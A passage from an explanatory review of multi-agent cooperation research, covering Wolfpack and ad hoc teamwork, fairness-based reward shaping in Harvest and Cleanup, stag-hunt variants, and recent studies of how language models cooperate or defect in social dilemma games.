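Agents that had trained as a team did poorly with strangers. The two joint-training methods earned 19.2 and 2.2 points. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), a longer account of the same work, explains that joint training produces policies that are best only with the partners used in training. The same weakness appeared when researchers swapped partners between training runs in laser tag. The longer account also extends GPL to learners that see only part of their surroundings.

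Later researchers have improved on GPL in this version of Wolfpack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, also trained learners in teams of up to three, but tested them in teams of up to nine. Their main method beat GPL in most tests across Wolfpack and a food-collecting game. They required the value that GPL gives to each pair of moves to be zero or more, which assumes that agents gain from acting together. Forcing these values to be negative made performance much worse.

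Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of representing the team. One included only the learner's links with each teammate, and the other also included the links between teammates. The simpler version tended to work better in small teams and with kinds of teammate not seen in training, while the fuller one worked better in large teams. In *Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling*, Sun and colleagues (2025) report better results and faster learning than earlier methods on four tasks, including Wolfpack.

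These studies compare learning methods under a fixed reward rule, so they don't measure how much the penalty for approaching alone affects cooperation. A Stag Hunt task in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) has a similar risk, since the whole team receives a penalty if an agent tries to catch a stag without enough help. In this task, several agents train together and must also work with teammates outside their control. They did better with all four kinds of outside teammate when the network that evaluated their actions during training also accounted for those teammates. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four kinds.

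## What did Wolfpack change in research on cooperative AI?

Later researchers have used the definition of a sequential social dilemma far more than Wolfpack itself. In 2026 they still use it to pose problems about cooperation, but they usually test their solutions on other games. Their experiments also give no simple answer to whether more capable agents cooperate more, a question that arose from Wolfpack and Gathering together.

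### From two players to many

R, P, S and T describe a game between two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the framework to larger groups in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*. An agent's payoff then depends on how many of the others cooperate, so they compared the payoffs for cooperating and defecting at each number of cooperators. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses a version of the framework with three conditions. The group's total reward must rise when any agent switches to cooperation, each agent must do better by defecting in at least one situation, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

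Hughes and colleagues also changed the agents' rewards to encourage cooperation. Their method lowers an agent's reward when others are earning more or less than it is:

adjusted reward of agent i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here N is the number of agents, the sums run over all the other agents j, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The penalty for having a lower e than others is set by α, and a high α gives an agent that is behind a reason to reduce the others' rewards. The penalty for having a higher e is set by β, and a high β reduces what an agent gains by exploiting the group.

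### Fairness between unequal agents

The penalties work as intended only if agents that behave alike also receive similar rewards. Demir and colleagues examined cases where the rewards differ, such as that of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Both still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the prisoner with the conviction testifies and the other stays silent, the first serves five years and the second serves three. A rule that compared only their sentences would treat the defector as the victim.

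Demir and colleagues made three changes to the fairness penalties:

1. They measured each agent's running total against its own lowest and highest totals so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the two prisoners have identical payoffs.
2. They allowed larger penalties for agents whose actions affect others more.
3. They let agents estimate each other's earnings from what nearby agents could see and pass on, so no agent needed to know everyone's rewards at every step.

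They then trained independent learners with DQNs, as in the 2017 work, on two games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent can collect coins of either colour, but an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. One agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Without any fairness penalty, both took every coin they could and their average return fell to zero. The original penalty produced some cooperation. With the revised one, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

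The second game was Harvest, in which ten agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five earned 1.5 per apple and the other five earned 0.5. The original penalty was so heavy for the low earners that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Another fairness method sets a target for the balance between an agent's own rewards and everyone else's. Although it was meant to encourage cooperation, it gave the low earners a reason to defect, and they aimed their beams at the high earners because removing them narrowed the gap. The revised version removed this pattern.

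The new scale may have a weakness because it depends on what an agent has earned so far rather than what it could earn. An agent that has always done badly may reach the top of its own narrow range with a small improvement.

This study uses the 2017 definition in full but takes nothing from the rules of Wolfpack.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, used the framework to study how an agent that sees only its own rewards can cooperate without being exploited. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then estimates the partner's payoff by swapping the two roles in its own reward estimates. It has one policy that adds this payoff to its own and another that subtracts it, and it switches between them according to how the partner behaves, much like tit-for-tat. A single such agent could lead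 ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The tests covered three repeated matrix games, including a Stag Hunt, and a small version of the game Cleanup.

### Which games became standard tests?

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes Cleanup and a version of Harvest as standard benchmarks. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a river is clean enough. An agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river gets no reward for doing so, while everyone benefits from the extra apples. Both games belong to Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that Leibo and other researchers released in 2021.

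One reason researchers prefer Harvest and Cleanup to Wolfpack may be that these games can show effects of group size that a game for two wolves can't. When researchers added players to Harvest one at a time, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven picked everything, and nothing grew back. An agent keeps the whole value of an apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the group, so it gains less from restraint as the group grows.

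Both games were common tests by 2022, when Wei, Ogura and colleagues used them to compare reward schemes in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Agents that valued both the others' future rewards and an equal distribution earned more as a group than agents with the 2018 inequity penalties.

Gathering is also still in use. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play Gathering and Cleanup, while an AI coding agent revised the models' instructions and tools. When the goal was to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent in Cleanup, the coding agent added a fairness mechanism in every run, usually a cleaning rota. With one of the two language models, the fairer programs reduced the total reward by only 1 per cent. However, a single program controlled all the agents. Gallego points out that this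 turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, because no agent is free to pursue its own interest.

None of these five studies used Wolfpack. Five papers are too few to show how rare the game is in the field, but they suggest that its influence on this line of research came mainly through the definition. Research on ad hoc teamwork has separately used a modified version of Wolfpack.

Two papers that set out research agendas for the field are harder to connect to the game. Leibo worked on the 2017 Wolfpack research and co-wrote both *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), but this is weak evidence that Wolfpack shaped either agenda. Later researchers cite both for broad points. Morri and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on the importance of cooperation among learning agents, and a 2026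 study of language models cites the 2025 paper on how little is known about their collective behaviour.

Some accounts of the 2017 experiments leave out that the wolves often learned to hunt together. TechRadar ran a headline saying that computers were "just as selfish as humans". *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) summarised the work as showing that independent learners "converge to defection" even when cooperation would benefit them all. That summary is wrong for Wolfpack and too simple for Gathering, where agents fired less when apples were plentiful. It better describes the agents that Demir and colleagues trained without fairness penalties.

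### Newer stag hunts

Several recent studies examine a problem close to Wolfpack's, but in games that researchers built separately. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) adapts a stag hunt from Melting Pot to a nine-by-nine grid. Each of the two agents earns 2 if it chooses the hare, whatever its partner does. If it chooses the stag, it earns 4 when its partner does too and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximizes only its average reward should choose the stag if it expects its partner to do so more than half the time.

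The researchers varied how risk-averse the agents were, meaning how much extra weight they gave to bad outcomes. Highly risk-averse agents settled on hunting the hare and earned about 20 as a team, while less risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and earned about 60. The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low values of its risk setting mean more caution, but the results fit the reading used in its experiments, where low values mean more caution.

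Hunting hares, the cautious choice, also had an advantage. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed action, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their original reward than the stag hunters did. But the stag hunters earned more to begin with, so a pair could lose two-thirds of its reward and still earn about as much as a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

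This suggests another reason agents may fail to cooperate, besides low payoffs and the difficulty of learning how. It may not explain much about the original wolves, which had no setting for risk. The 2026 method also computes a joint solution for both agents at each step, whereas each wolf learned independently.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, looked at commitment instead. On a 20-by-20 grid, some agents pursued a stag whatever happened, while others kept re-estimating which prey was worth hunting. The value of commitment depended on how many hunters a stag required:

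- With two hunters required, adding committed agents lowered the group's payoff, because the flexible agents could already coordinate.
- With three or four, a few committed agents helped but too many did harm.
- With five or six, each additional committed agent helped.
- With seven or more, a few made no difference, and the group needed a larger number before its payoff improved.

Since Wolfpack's team reward also involves two hunters, these results give little reason to expect that stubborn wolves would have done better. But the comparison is loose, because the agents in these results followed planning rules rather than learning from rewards.

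### Language models in large groups

Research on social dilemmas now includes language models, which can choose a strategy from a written description without training on the game. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Leibo was again a co-author. Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The researchers asked for strategies that served either the group or the individual, and collected 512 of each kind per model for each of three games, for a total of 9,216.

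All three games last 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players decide how heavily to use a resource that can run out.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that played one of these strategies. After every set of games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. This continued for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the lowest possible (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

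| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. The rules partly explain this. In the public goods game, the fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players, so a player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to contain only cooperative strategies, which then earn enough for others to copy them.

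The drift towards selfishness depends on the assumption that users copy whoever earns more. Real users may stay with a familiar product or care about more than their own payoff. The results also varied with how strongly users favoured higher earners when copying, although larger groups remained riskier.

The experiment shows that models can interpret the same instruction differently. In the public goods game, groups of selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups of selfish GPT strategies came close to the minimum. The experiment doesn't test whether capability affects cooperation, because all three models are smaller versions from different developers and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort.

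### Do more capable agents cooperate more?

Larger networks made wolves more cooperative and agents in the Gathering game less cooperative. Researchers can make a similar comparison with language models, but many studies change several things at once or measure cooperation in a game that is not a social dilemma.

In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) described 15 positions in a five-by-five stag hunt to models of different sizes from one family, and asked each model whether to go for the stag or the hare. Llama 3.1 8B chose the stag, the cooperative choice, nearly nine times in ten. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B chose it slightly less than half the time, but was better at judging when to cooperate, agreeing far more often with two expert judges. The models made single choices and did not have to carry out a hunt, so the test provides little evidence about whether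 size would help with coordination.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with models that do not. They placed seven copies of a model in a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

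But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the others came from three developers, so the difference could reflect how OpenAI trained its models as well as reasoning itself. In a cleaner comparison within the same study, o3-mini contributed more, not less, as its reasoning effort increased, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

Although the agents contributed more, their average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens, below the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment may be part of the reason, since each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target, and agents punished more often relative to rewarding at higher effort. These comparisons test the effect of reasoning, which is only one part of capability.

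Reasoning may also affect when models cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that overall cooperation rates varied less among reasoning models than among other models, and that reasoning models relied more on their partner's strategy.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut measured capability directly in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) and found no clear relationship between it and cooperation. They gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies, and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Across eight models, performance correlated with a general capability score at 0.16. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

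The most striking contrast was between o3, which reached 17 per cent of the best possible performance, and the less capable o3-mini, which reached 50 per cent. But when the researchers automated the requests for information, so that agents only had to decide whether to share it, the two models scored 15 and 17 per cent. The original gap is therefore poor evidence that o3 was less willing to help. Agents in this game also lost nothing by sharing information and gained nothing by withholding it. Neither greed nor fear gave them a motive to withhold it, so the study tests capability outside a social dilemma.

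Affonso (2026) made the broadest comparison, testing 25 language models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning or generation did.

Within one developer's range, stronger models sometimes cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's models. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of capability in a social dilemma, but newer and larger models also differ in their training, so it can't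 isolate that effect.

A single cooperation rate can also hide why a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds.
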